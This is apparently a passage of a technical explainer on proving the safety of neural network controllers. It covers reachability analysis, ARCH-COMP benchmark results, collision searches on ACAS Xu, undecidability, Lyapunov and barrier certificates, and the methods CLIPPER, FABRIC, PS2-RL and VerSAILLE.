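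A proof covers only the inputs in its specification. For the braking car's control network, these are easy to state. An engineer could ask whether the command is at least 0.72 whenever the distance is between 20 and 25 m and the speed is between 15 and 16 m/s. This is enough to satisfy the earlier minimum-braking rule throughout the box, but it is stricter than necessary. At 25 m and 15 m/s, the rule requires only 0.36. A more precise approach is to include the rule in the calculation and ask whether

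π(d, v) − (v²/(2d) − 2.53)/5.40 ≥ 0

throughout the box. α,β-CROWN supports the squares and divisions that this needs. The competition's new specification language can also compare two runs of the same network. An engineer could use it to ask whether, at a given speed, a shorter distance ever leads to weaker braking.

The usual specification for images starts with one photograph and lets each pixel vary within a small range. Allowing every pixel in a 32-by-32 grayscale image to change by one grey level up or down covers up to 3^1024 images, or about 10^488. Nearly all of them look like the original with faint noise. If a car moves a metre closer to an obstacle, the new image from its camera will usually fall outside these ranges. Widening them to include it would also admit a vast number of images that no camera would record, and the network may fail on some of those.

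Some benchmarks use more realistic changes. One calculates how each pixel could vary as a camera moves by up to a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a tiny angle. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 questions, but a car at 30 m/s travels a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a millionth of a second. Another benchmark attaches a network that generates images from five inputs, a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings. The verifier then has to consider only those five inputs, but the proof covers only the images that the generator can produce.

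## Do bounds on the outputs keep the whole system safe over time?

Bounds on a controller's outputs can be used to prove that the whole system stays safe only when they are combined with a model of the plant, because each bound covers one command and a collision results from many in a row. To prove that the braking car stops in time, a program has to calculate which distances and speeds are possible after each command, then use them as the input ranges for the next one. This works today for small networks over a few seconds. Over longer periods, errors in the bounds tend to build up until the bounds are too loose to prove safety.

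### One step of the calculation

Suppose the braking car is 58 to 60 m from the obstacle and moving at 24 to 25 m/s, and a verifier proves that the network's command is between 0.6 and 0.8 for every state in these ranges. The plant's equations then give the possible distances and speeds after one 0.05 s step. The distance is at least 58 − 0.05 × 25 = 56.75 m and at most 60 − 0.05 × 24 = 58.80 m. The speed falls by 0.29 to 0.34 m/s, to between 23.66 and 24.71 m/s.

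The program checks whether the new box contains a collision. If not, it bounds the network's output over the new box and repeats the calculation. For a controller that observes the state directly, each step has the form

U_t ⊇ π(X_t),  X_{t+1} ⊇ f(X_t, U_t),

where X_t contains every possible state at step t and U_t contains every possible command. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that many steps from every starting state in X_0. If one does, the answer is "unknown", because the unsafe state may exist only in the over-approximation.

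The box above already contains impossible states. A car can be at 56.75 m only if it was moving at 25 m/s, so its speed must now be at least 24.66 m/s. But the box also includes a state with that distance and a speed of 23.66 m/s, and the next step will include states that follow from this impossible one.

### How small errors become large ones

A plant with a single state variable shows how quickly the bounds can grow. Let the next state be x′ = x + u, and let the controller choose u = −0.5x. The state halves at every step, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 is within about 0.001 of zero after ten steps.

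If we now bound the state and the command separately, x between −1 and 1 gives u between −0.5 and 0.5, so their sum is between −1.5 and 1.5. The interval grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step and reaches about ±58 after ten, which is 59,049 times too wide. A better network verifier would not have helped, because the bound on u was exact at every step. The error comes from ignoring that u is negative whenever x is positive.

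Linear bounds on the command keep the connection between the command and the state. Suppose a verifier proves only that u is within 0.01 of −0.5x. Substituting this into the plant's equation shows that x′ is within 0.01 of 0.5x. After ten steps the state is provably within about 0.021 of zero, even though the bound on the command is now less precise.

Boxes cause a separate problem when the plant rotates the set of states. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides √2 times as long. The next step turns that larger box and draws a new one around it, so the error compounds. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the sides of the box are 16 times too long. Engineers call this the wrapping effect, and it matters for vehicles that turn.

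### Ways to keep the bounds tight

A Taylor model represents the state at each moment as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small error interval. In the example above, the polynomial after ten steps is x₀/1024. A real plant's state keeps changing while the controller holds its last command, so the polynomial usually also includes time.

Another option is a more flexible shape than a box, such as a zonotope. A zonotope is the set of all points formed by adding fixed vectors to a centre point, with each vector multiplied by its own factor between −1 and 1. If x = s and u = −0.5s share the factor s, their sum is 0.5s, so the zonotope preserves the cancellation. Rotating a zonotope only rotates its centre and vectors, so rotation causes no wrapping effect. Polynomial zonotopes also allow products of the factors, so they can fit curved sets.

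Mixed-integer programs can describe a ReLU network exactly, and they can include the plant too. Engineers replace each curved function in the plant with upper and lower bounds made of straight pieces, then use a solver to find the smallest and largest possible value of each state variable. Solving one step at a time still produces a box after each step. Symbolic unrolling avoids these intermediate boxes by linking several steps in one problem, so the solver cannot combine a state at one step with an incompatible state at the next. But each added step puts another copy of the network and the plant into the problem, which soon becomes too large. Many tools therefore unroll a few steps, compute a box, and start again from it.

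Splitting the starting set makes any of these methods more accurate, but cutting each of 12 state variables in half already produces 4,096 pieces.

### What the tools proved in 2026

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition, includes a category for plants with neural network controllers. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines the linear bounds of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models for the plant. The fourth tool, immrax, uses intervals and polytopes (flat-sided sets).

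The controllers are tiny by current standards. The car-following controller has five layers of 20 neurons, and none of the controllers has more than a thousand neurons. Each proof below holds for every starting state in a small set, over the period shown.

| Benchmark | Period | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a safe distance from a braking car | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
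| Cart on a spring (TORA), ReLU controller | 20 s | 9.0 s | 2.9 s | No proof | 66 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | No proof | 7.1 s |
| Single pendulum | 1 s | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | Violation | 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 1 s | No proof | 67 s | No proof | 825 s |
| Turning a rigid body (attitude control) | 3 s | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | Unclear | 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof | No proof |
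| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | No proof | No proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 10 s | 227 s, smaller starting set | No proof | No proof | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | No proof | No proof | No proof | No proof |

All four tools also verified two other TORA controllers. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach found genuine violations in an airplane benchmark and in a second double-pendulum benchmark. Immrax's attitude result is listed as "unclear" because the competition's results table marks it as a violation, while the accompanying text describes it as a proof.

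In a benchmark for vertical collision avoidance between aircraft, safety can depend on how the pilot follows the network's advice. The network issues advisories such as "do not climb", and the pilot may choose among several accelerations that comply. For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved the encounter safe if the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, but found a near collision if the pilot makes the worst permitted choice.

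Some of the proofs cover only a small fraction of the intended starting states. CORA verified the balanced pole only after the starting range of each of the four variables was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves under 3% of the original volume. The pole's controller updates every 0.02 s, or 500 times in ten seconds, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the bounds looser. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only after the starting range of each of six variables was cut to 1% of its original width, which leaves a trillionth of the volume.

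Nobody has solved the docking problem, even though its plant is linear. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the specification, a speed limit that rises with the distance to the target and is nonlinear in the position and velocity variables. The benchmark also leaves almost no margin. At the nearest corner of the starting set, the limit is about 0.403 m/s and the fastest spacecraft is moving at 0.396 m/s. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the range of starting velocities.

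Training can greatly change verification times. CORA verified the robust navigation controller, which was trained on whole sets of states rather than single points, about 180 times faster than the ordinary one. Both have the same architecture, so a network's size is only a rough guide to how hard its closed loop is to verify.

The previous year's competition used the same 12 benchmarks and hardware. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists the four tools above and a fifth, NNV, which was not entered the next year. The four tools settled essentially the same problems in both years. The main improvement was in JuliaReach's speed. Its time fell from 232 to 66 seconds on the ReLU version of TORA, and from 40 to 14 minutes on the double pendulum. Closed-loop verification is still far behind verification of single outputs, which can sometimes handle networks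 with over 100 million parameters.

The single pendulum shows that a proof also depends on how engineers model time. Three tools proved that the pendulum meets its specification when the controller updates every 0.05 s and holds its command between updates. Another tool, immrax, assumes that the command changes continuously, and it found a violation with the same network.

### CLIPPER: one calculation for network and plant

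Fast network verifiers use linear bounds and graphics processors, but they have rules only for a fixed list of simple operations. A plant often contains functions of several variables, such as speed times the cosine of the heading. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces RAIL, a method that gives such functions the same kind of linear bounds that these verifiers use for neurons.

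RAIL starts with upper and lower limits on the function at the points of a grid. For x² between 0 and 2, with grid points at 0, 1 and 2, the straight lines joining (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4) are never below the curve and at most 0.25 above it. Lowering them by 0.25 therefore gives lines that are never above the curve. RAIL then chooses a slope, say 2, and finds the highest line with that slope that is not above any lowered point and the lowest that is not below any original point. These are 2x − 1.25 and 2x. Any slope gives valid bounds, so the program can adjust the slopes to tighten the bounds, as α,β-CROWN does for neurons. Splitting the range at 1 and using slopes of 1 and 3 reduces the gap between the lines from 1.25 to 0.25.

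With the plant in this form, RAIL can join a copy of the controller and a copy of the plant for every time step into one large graph. It then carries linear bounds from the last step back to the starting state, which preserves the connections between steps.

CLIPPER is the branch-and-bound algorithm that runs on this graph. It can split a neuron's input, as network verifiers do, or the range of a state variable at any step. For example, it could separate the runs in which a car exceeds 12 m/s at step 40 from the rest, then compute narrower ranges for each group over the remaining steps. It uses gradients to estimate which split will improve the bounds most. To save time, it first computes a box for each step and uses the linked calculation only where the boxes fail to prove the property.

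Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, which they converted to discrete time by replacing each plant's continuous motion with straight-line steps. Eight of the specifications hold in the converted version. These are the times for those eight, including OvertPoly, an earlier mixed-integer tool:

| Benchmark | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
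| Keeping a safe distance | 0.5 s | 60.4 s | 10.0 s | 12.0 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | 0.7 s | 2.0 s | 6.1 s | 562 s |
| Unicycle | 79 s | 13 s | No proof | 3,941 s |
| Attitude control | 3.5 s | No proof | 20 s | Not supported |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 865 s | 265 s | No proof | Not supported |
| Navigation, robust training | 106 s | 7.4 s | No proof | Not supported |
| Quadrotor | No proof | No proof | No proof | Not supported |
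| Spacecraft docking | No proof | No proof | No proof | Not supported |

On the other four problems, where the specification fails, CLIPPER still computed reachable sets. That brings its total to 10 of 12 problems, compared with eight for CORA and seven for immrax. CLIPPER was at least 3.5 times faster than the mixed-integer tools OvertPoly and OVERTVerify on every problem they support, and about 1,400 times faster in one case. It also accepts controllers with smooth activation functions, which those tools cannot encode.

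CLIPPER's lead over CORA is less certain. CORA had the smallest final set on six problems and CLIPPER on two. CLIPPER reports its sets as boxes, and the wrapping effect probably explains why it was slower on the unicycle and the navigating robot, both of which turn. The conversion to discrete time also changes the problems. In the competition's continuous version, CORA proved the quadrotor safe in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach verified several benchmarks that its discrete-time form could not. The single pendulum fails its specification in the discrete-time version, although three tools had proved that the continuous version meets it.

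The experiments also provide little evidence about large controllers, which are the main reason for using this kind of bound. CLIPPER could split neurons but never did, even in a test with an image-processing network. In the first pass on the unicycle, only seven of the controller's 500 neurons had inputs that could be either positive or negative. Most of the looseness came from the plant, so splitting the states helped more. With the number of pieces fixed at 96, allowing splits in the middle of a run made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set.

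### FABRIC: working backwards from a collision

A program can also start from the unsafe states and calculate which earlier states could lead to them. If the forward and backward sets don't meet, no run connects a starting state to a collision. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) combine the two directions in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*. Of the unicycle's 50 steps, they ran 47 forward from the start and three backward from the end.

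FABRIC searches for the states that could lead to a collision in one step, starting with the whole region where the system operates. A mixed-integer solver finds the smallest and largest value of each variable among the states whose next state could be unsafe. These values define a box, and FABRIC repeats the calculation within that box. The bounds on the plant are tighter over a smaller region, so the box shrinks again. On the attitude benchmark, repeating the calculation made the backward set about 200 times smaller.

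The kind of error allowed in a backward set depends on the aim. For avoiding a collision, the set must contain every state from which a collision is possible, and it may include others. If the aim is to reach a goal, the set must contain only states that are certain to get there, whatever the disturbance. FABRIC finds a set of this second kind by testing sample points, fitting a box among those that reach the goal, and accepting the box only if a forward calculation proves that all of it reaches the goal.

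FABRIC took 793 seconds on the unicycle with the largest controller, while forward analysis alone took 2,928. Both times include the goal and collision checks. On the easier TORA benchmark, forward analysis took two to three seconds, and FABRIC took about eight times as long. On attitude control, FABRIC took about twice as long in total, though its collision check alone was faster. Backward steps take a lot of computation, so they are worth adding only when the forward calculation is slow.

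### Collisions with the ACAS Xu networks

Most verification work on the ACAS Xu networks concerns single outputs, such as the advice to turn when another aircraft is straight ahead. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, asked whether the networks prevent collisions.

The analysis makes the problem as easy as possible for the networks by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory at once, and the other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed. A collision means that the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

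Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. This let them run the networks on each possible rounded input instead of calculating bounds. Between advisories the aircraft's motion is linear in suitable coordinates, so they could trace it backwards exactly. They divided the collision states into about 1.27 million groups and, for each one, searched for a path back to an encounter that starts outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet.

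The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters without rounding, and the original networks also failed. In one case, the network reasonably advised a turn as soon as the other aircraft came into range, but its own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In a second, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path when the system turned it back into danger. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision. At that moment, the measured angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but very different inputs to a network.

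Random testing rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of about 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, and about one per 21 million when the altitude difference was shrinking. In 150 million equal-altitude simulations, no aircraft using the system collided while flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

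The researchers did find a proof for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies to the version with rounded inputs, which an engineer could choose to install. But the analysis checks for collisions only once per second of flight. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each could cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks, so a complete proof would also have to cover the time in between.

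### Why no program can settle every case for all time

The proofs above all cover only a fixed number of steps. Schilling and Zimmermann proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that without such a limit the general question is undecidable. No program can correctly determine in finite time, for every plant and network, whether the system will ever reach a given set of states. Undecidability is a stronger obstacle than NP-completeness, which concerns only how long an answer takes.

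The result holds even for a plant that simply adopts the command as its next state, with one starting state and a ReLU network that has three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. The proof makes the network run a computer program. The three numbers in the state are the current line of the program and the values of two counters. Each line adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. ReLUs can select the right line. For whole numbers n and k, the expression

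ReLU(n − k + 1) − 2·ReLU(n − k) + ReLU(n − k − 1)

is 1 if n = k and 0 otherwise, so the network can apply the instruction on line k only when the program is there. Two counters are enough to imitate any computer program, given enough steps. Deciding whether the system ever reaches the "stop" line would therefore solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Physical limits on the state, such as a car's maximum speed, don't automatically remove undecidability. The counters in this proof can grow without limit, but Schilling and Zimmermann cite an earlier undecidability result for networks whose neurons have bounded outputs.

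Undecidability rules out a universal method, but a proof for a particular controller may still exist and be easy to find. Analysis over a fixed number of steps also remains possible. If the plant switches between linear rules, a program can in principle compute the exact reachable set one step at a time. It will eventually find an unsafe state if the system can reach one, but it may run forever if the system is safe.

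The braking car avoids this difficulty because its speed falls by at least 0.05 × 2.53 = 0.1265 m/s at every step. The car always stops within 238 steps, so a proof over 238 steps covers every run. A car in traffic or a drone holding its position has no such limit on its number of steps.

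## Can safety be proved for all time?

Engineers can prove that a system is safe for all time by finding a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves. To show that the system never leaves the set, a program only has to check that every state in the set leads to a state in the set after one step, because the same then holds after any number of steps. Finding such a set is hard. The general question is undecidable, so no method can succeed for every safe system, and a failed search does not show that a system is unsafe.

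### One step instead of an endless simulation

A set is forward invariant under a given controller if a system that starts in the set never leaves it. A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, permitted actions can keep the system inside forever. Engineers usually describe these sets with a function of the state, called a certificate.

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the desired resting state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. If g(x) is the state that follows x when the controller is running, the usual condition is

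V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some κ between 0 and 1.

After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, so the state approaches rest. The level set of all states where V is below some number ρ is then forward invariant. If this set contains no unsafe states, V proves safety as well as stability.

For the earlier plant x′ = x + u with the controller u = −0.5x, the function V = x² gives V(g(x)) = 0.25V(x), which proves stability from every starting state and for all time. If a verifier has proved only that the command is within 0.01 of −0.5x, V is certain to fall only while |x| is above 0.02. The proof then shows that the state gets to within about 0.02 of zero, but not that it settles at zero. Proofs about neural controllers often leave out a small region around the resting state for this reason.

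A barrier function h proves safety without requiring the system to come to rest, so it suits a car in traffic. It is zero or positive on the safe side of a boundary, and it must satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh, for some α > 0.

The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall. It therefore never drops below h(0)e^(−αt), so h stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative.

A contraction certificate shows that the distance between two runs of the same system shrinks at a steady rate, where a matrix M(x) defines distance near each state x. This is useful for a walking robot, which has no single resting state. But two runs can converge and still reach an unsafe state, so proving safety also requires knowing where one of them goes.

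### A barrier for the braking car

Full braking stops the car in v²/15.86 metres, so a natural barrier function is the distance left over:

h = d − v²/15.86.

The distance falls at rate v, and the speed falls at 2.53 + 5.40u. Hence

dh/dt = −v + v(2.53 + 5.40u)/7.93.

Under full braking the two terms cancel and h stays constant, while gentler braking reduces it. If h may fall no faster than h per second (α = 1), rearranging gives

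u ≥ 1 − 1.469h/v.

At 30 m and 20 m/s, h is about 4.8 m, so the command must be at least 0.65. At 60 m and the same speed, the right side is negative, so the rule allows any command. At h = 0, the rule requires full braking.

Engineers can in this way derive the kind of input-dependent output set that a constraint layer enforces. The right side never exceeds 1 while h is zero or positive, so the brake can always satisfy the rule. With α = 1, the barrier rule requires less braking than the earlier constant-braking rule when the car is more than one second from the obstacle at its current speed, and more braking when it is closer. At 60 m and 25 m/s, the constant-braking rule requires a command of 0.50, but the barrier rule requires no braking yet because full braking would still leave about 21 m to spare. A larger α allows later and harder braking. With α = 2, the minimum command at 30 m and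 20 m/s drops from 0.65 to 0.30.

The derivation assumes that the controller can adjust the brake continuously. With the benchmark's steps of 0.05 s, even full braking reduces h by about 1 cm per step, so a car that starts exactly on the boundary crosses it. Subtracting another 0.025v corrects this. The function

H = d − v²/15.86 − 0.025v

stays constant under full braking in steps, apart from the last one, for which a margin of 3 mm is enough. If H may fall by at most 5% per step, the minimum command at 30 m and 20 m/s rises from 0.65 to 0.68. At 0.10 m and 1 m/s, where the constant-braking rule accepted 0.46 and led to a collision, the corrected barrier rule requires 0.98.

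An engineer can now replace the car's 238-step analysis with a check of one step. The network's command must meet the rule for every combination of distance from 0 to 60 m and speed from 0 to 30 m/s where H is not negative. States with negative H are exempt because the proof does not cover them.

### From a level set to a box

Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN check conditions over boxes, but the boundaries of invariant sets are usually curved. Li and colleagues warn that requiring V to decrease everywhere in a box around the set often fails, even when a good certificate exists. For example, a pendulum in one corner of the box may be falling too fast for its motor to catch.

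They instead build the level set into the condition. For every state x in the box, the verifier must prove that

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in the box.

States outside the level set satisfy the first part automatically. The next state must stay in the box because V might also be below ρ outside the box, where nobody has checked anything.

In continuous time, the verifier also has to bound the slope of V and check that the motion never points outwards where the level set meets a face of the box. Disturbances add more inputs to the verification problem. If a disturbance can add at most ν to V in one step, then a system starting at the edge of the level set has V of at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν after the step, so it stays inside as long as ν is no more than κρ.

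Contraction is harder to check because the condition involves both a state and its distance from a neighbouring state, so for a drone with six state variables, the verifier has to cover 12 inputs.

### Training the controller and the certificate together

Few neural controllers come with a known Lyapunov function. Many researchers therefore train two networks at once, one for the controller and one for the Lyapunov function, V. Training penalises states where V does not decrease, but low average error is not sufficient because one such state breaks the proof.

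Counterexample-guided training addresses this by repeatedly training both networks on a set of states, searching for states that violate the condition and adding them to the training data. When the search finds no more violations, a verifier tries to prove that none exist. For the braking car, a command of 0.60 at 30 m and 20 m/s would be a counterexample, because the barrier rule requires at least 0.65 there.

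Lujie Yang, Hongkai Dai and colleagues used this approach in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024). They used gradients to search for violations, rewarded larger level sets and verified the result with α,β-CROWN. Their test systems included a pendulum, a vehicle following a path and a drone with six state variables moving in a vertical plane.

Even when the search makes violations rare, the resulting network can be difficult to verify. Li and colleagues describe certified training, which uses the verifier's bounds in the training objective. The bounds come from ordinary matrix operations, so the computer can calculate how each weight affects them. The computer divides the box into pieces, computes the worst possible violation on each piece and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It splits any piece that remains unproved, as a verifier would. On the planar drone,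 the resulting model was five times faster to verify than one from counterexample-guided training.

### Certificates for reinforcement learning policies

Reinforcement learning already produces a function that resembles a Lyapunov function. Its value function J estimates the total future cost from each state, and if all future costs count equally, J falls by the cost of each step. But most algorithms discount a cost k steps ahead by γ^k, with γ below 1. If ℓ is the cost of the current step, then

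J(x) = ℓ + γJ(x′).

So J falls only if ℓ is greater than (1 − γ)J(x). With γ = 0.99, the current step must account for more than 1% of the discounted total.

*Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) adds a correction to J and lets the corrected value rise at some steps, as long as a weighted average of it over the next M steps is below its current value. With M = 2 and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the sequence 1.0, 1.3, 0.6 passes, because (0.4 × 1.3 + 1.6 × 0.6)/2 = 0.74, which is below 1.0. The weights average at least 1, so at least one of the next M values must be lower than the current one. A pendulum that has to swing back and forth to build up speed can meet this condition more easily than a condition that requires a fall at every step.

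For the linear plant x′ = 2x + u, the optimal policy is stable whenever γ is above 1/3. An earlier one-step method could prove stability only for γ above 0.81. Using two steps lowered that limit to 0.62, and longer horizons brought it closer to 1/3.

Long and colleagues also trained certificates for existing neural policies that swing up a pendulum or a pole on a cart. The condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for the pendulum and all one million for the cart, but no verifier checked the states in between. By the 3/n formula used for road miles, a million successes show only, with 95% confidence, that at most about three in a million states sampled the same way would violate the condition.

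Training the controller and certificate together did produce formal proofs for the three systems from the 2024 work. Moving from one step to three roughly doubled the certified region for the pendulum and enlarged the regions for the other two systems by about 10%, though verification took longer. The relaxed condition also allows the state to leave the level set temporarily, so the engineer has to make sure that the whole surrounding box is safe.

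*ContractionPPO* (Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2026) tested a contraction certificate on a much more complex machine, a four-legged robot doing a handstand on a moving platform. The metric M was trained alongside the policy, with penalties for violations at states the robot visited in simulation. No verifier checked the metric. Instead, the paper gives a theorem with a bound that, if negative, would guarantee contraction at a chosen rate α. It reports no value for this bound, and the proof has a sign error, subtracting α where the condition being bounded adds it. As published, the test would pass the unstable plant dx/dt = x, where any two runs move apart, for every α above 2. With the sign corrected, every term in the bound is zero or positive, so the bound can never be negative and the theorem cannot certify anything.

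The experiments are still evidence that the penalty makes the robot steadier. The real robot stayed within 0.8 m of its starting point in winds of up to 9.6 m/s, although its training had included no such wind. The platform results are less clear because the results table and the text disagree. The table lists no failures in 2,500 episodes, while the text gives an average failure rate of 10%. For an ordinary policy, the failure rate is 99% in the table and 89% in the text.

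### How far explicit certificates scale

In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) verified certificates that account for bounded disturbances in systems with up to eight state variables. Because the disturbances never stop, the certificates guarantee that the state enters a small region around the resting point and stays near it.

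Their networks have built-in sensitivity limits, which also make it possible to bound how quickly the slopes change. This lets the verifier use far fewer pieces in branch and bound. Suppose a function's slope stays between −1 and 1. Its value at the centre of an interval that extends 0.1 to either side gives the smallest value on the interval to within 0.1. If the slope at the centre is also known, and the slope changes by at most 1 per unit, the uncertainty falls to 0.01. Halving the interval halves the first uncertainty but quarters the second.

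These are the times for checking that V falls, with a two-layer certificate on a desktop graphics card:

| System | State variables | Verification time |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 1.9 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 13 s |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 h |

Going from six to eight variables multiplied the time by about 68. A humanoid with dozens of joints is far beyond this method unless engineers can divide the problem into smaller ones.

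Wei and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN took 4.4 seconds on the pendulum and failed with numerical or internal errors on the other five systems. It can verify such certificates, though, since Long and colleagues used it successfully on a planar drone.

The certified region for the pendulum covered 72% to 75% of the state space, compared with 23% for a standard linear controller and 29% for an earlier neural method. However, the pendulum's motor can produce 15 N m, and gravity exerts at most 9.8 N m, so the motor can lift the pendulum directly from any angle. Long and colleagues' pendulum had only 2 N m against gravity's 10 N m and had to swing up gradually. They proved nothing about that task, and this suggests that a machine's physical limits can matter as much as its number of state variables.

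### PS2-RL: a learned way back to safety

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) presents PS2-RL, a method that uses a backup policy to define the invariant set instead of describing the whole set with a formula. The method starts with a small base set around a resting or steady state, in which a simple linear controller provably keeps the system. It then trains the backup policy to bring the system into the base set from as many other states as possible. A state belongs to the larger invariant set if the backup policy can bring the system from there to the base set within a fixed time T without breaking a safety rule.

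For the braking car, the base set could be all states in which the car is stopped before the obstacle, and the backup policy could be full braking. Stopping from 30 m/s takes 3.8 s. If T is at least that long, the method recovers exactly the region h ≥ 0. With T = 2 s, the region it recovers includes only speeds up to about 16 m/s. A gentler backup policy also makes the region smaller. If the policy always commanded 0.5, a car at 20 m/s would need to be 38 m from the obstacle instead of 25 m.

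The set is control-invariant because each step of the backup policy leaves a shorter safe route to the base set, where the linear controller takes over. The learned backup policy needs no proof of its own because the computer simulates it from the current state at every decision, and any state from which it would fail is outside the set.

During training, the backup policy receives a reward of β^N if it reaches the base set safely in N steps, and zero if it never does. Because β is below 1, faster routes receive higher rewards. With β = 0.99, the reward is 0.90 for arriving after 10 steps and 0.61 after 50.

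A second policy then learns the task. At each decision, the computer simulates the backup policy and calculates how a small change in the current state would affect the safety margin at each point along the simulated path. This turns the barrier condition at each point into a linear limit on the command, and a projection layer enforces these limits on the task policy's command. The backup policy's command always meets them, so at least one permitted command always exists. The guarantee holds for any task policy, even an untrained one, as long as the system starts inside the invariant set.

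### What PS2-RL achieved

Yun and colleagues tested the method on two simulated machines, each with a target path designed to break the safety rule. The simpler one was a unicycle that had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre of a lane while following a path that swung out to 2.5 m. The unicycle could recover from 33% of states with the learned backup policy, compared with 23% with a hand-designed one. The learned policy also cut the typical sideways error from 0.97 m to 0.53 m. In a separate test with a larger T, the learned set covered 98% of the largest possible invariant set at a speed of 5 m/s.

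The harder task was for a drone with ten state variables to fly a vertical loop under a ceiling at 3 m. The loop's highest point was at 3.5 m. The results cover ten training runs with 1,000 test flights each:

| Method | Flights without a violation | Worst violation | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low penalty | 47.3% | 0.62 m | 1.00 m |
| High penalty | 99.9% | 0.004 m | 1.14 m |
| Filter with a hand-derived barrier | 100% | 0 | 3.71 m |
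| Switching to a backup policy when necessary | 100% | 0 | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0 | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0 | 0.59 m |

The high-penalty policy was almost perfectly safe in these flights, but it had no proof of safety, and its error was about twice that of PS2-RL. The comparison with the barrier filter is less informative because that filter could correct only the drone's thrust, not its rotation. The two PS2-RL rows isolate the benefit of learning the backup policy. Close to the ceiling, the learned policy could recover from 69% of the relevant states, compared with 36% for the hand-designed one.

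These experiments are also some of the clearest evidence so far for training with a constraint layer in place. When Yun and colleagues added the layer to a policy trained without it, every flight was safe but tracking was 41% to 45% worse. When they removed the layer from a policy trained with it, no flight was safe. The policy had learned to rely on the layer, so switching it off could be dangerous.

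The computing time was modest. On one graphics processor, training the drone's backup policy took 40 minutes and training its task policy took almost 13 hours. Each decision then took 0.62 ms. Adding two walls raised the number of limits on the command from 110 to 312, but the time per decision rose only to 0.82 ms. A larger state mainly adds to the computation needed to simulate the backup policy and its sensitivities, which grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables. Computation grows much faster for methods that divide the whole state space into a grid.

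PS2-RL's main weakness is that it needs an exact, deterministic model of the plant. Suppose a wet road reduces the braking car's maximum deceleration from 7.93 to 6 m/s². A car at 20 m/s and 30 m from the obstacle is still inside the calculated set, but it now needs 33 m to stop. The layer would approve commands as if the car could still stop in time. The software also checks each route only at separate moments, so a proof for continuous motion needs further assumptions about how much the state can change between checks. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics, safety rules based on perception and tests on real machines to future work.

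### VerSAILLE: checking a network against a proved envelope

Engineers may already have a safety proof for a conventional controller. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, 2024) introduces VerSAILLE, which reuses such proofs for neural networks.

A control envelope is a rule that gives a set of permitted commands for each state. Engineers can use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion, to prove that the plant stays safe forever under any controller that obeys the envelope. A network verifier then only has to show that the network's command is permitted in every state in the invariant region. Together, the two proofs establish safety for an unlimited time.

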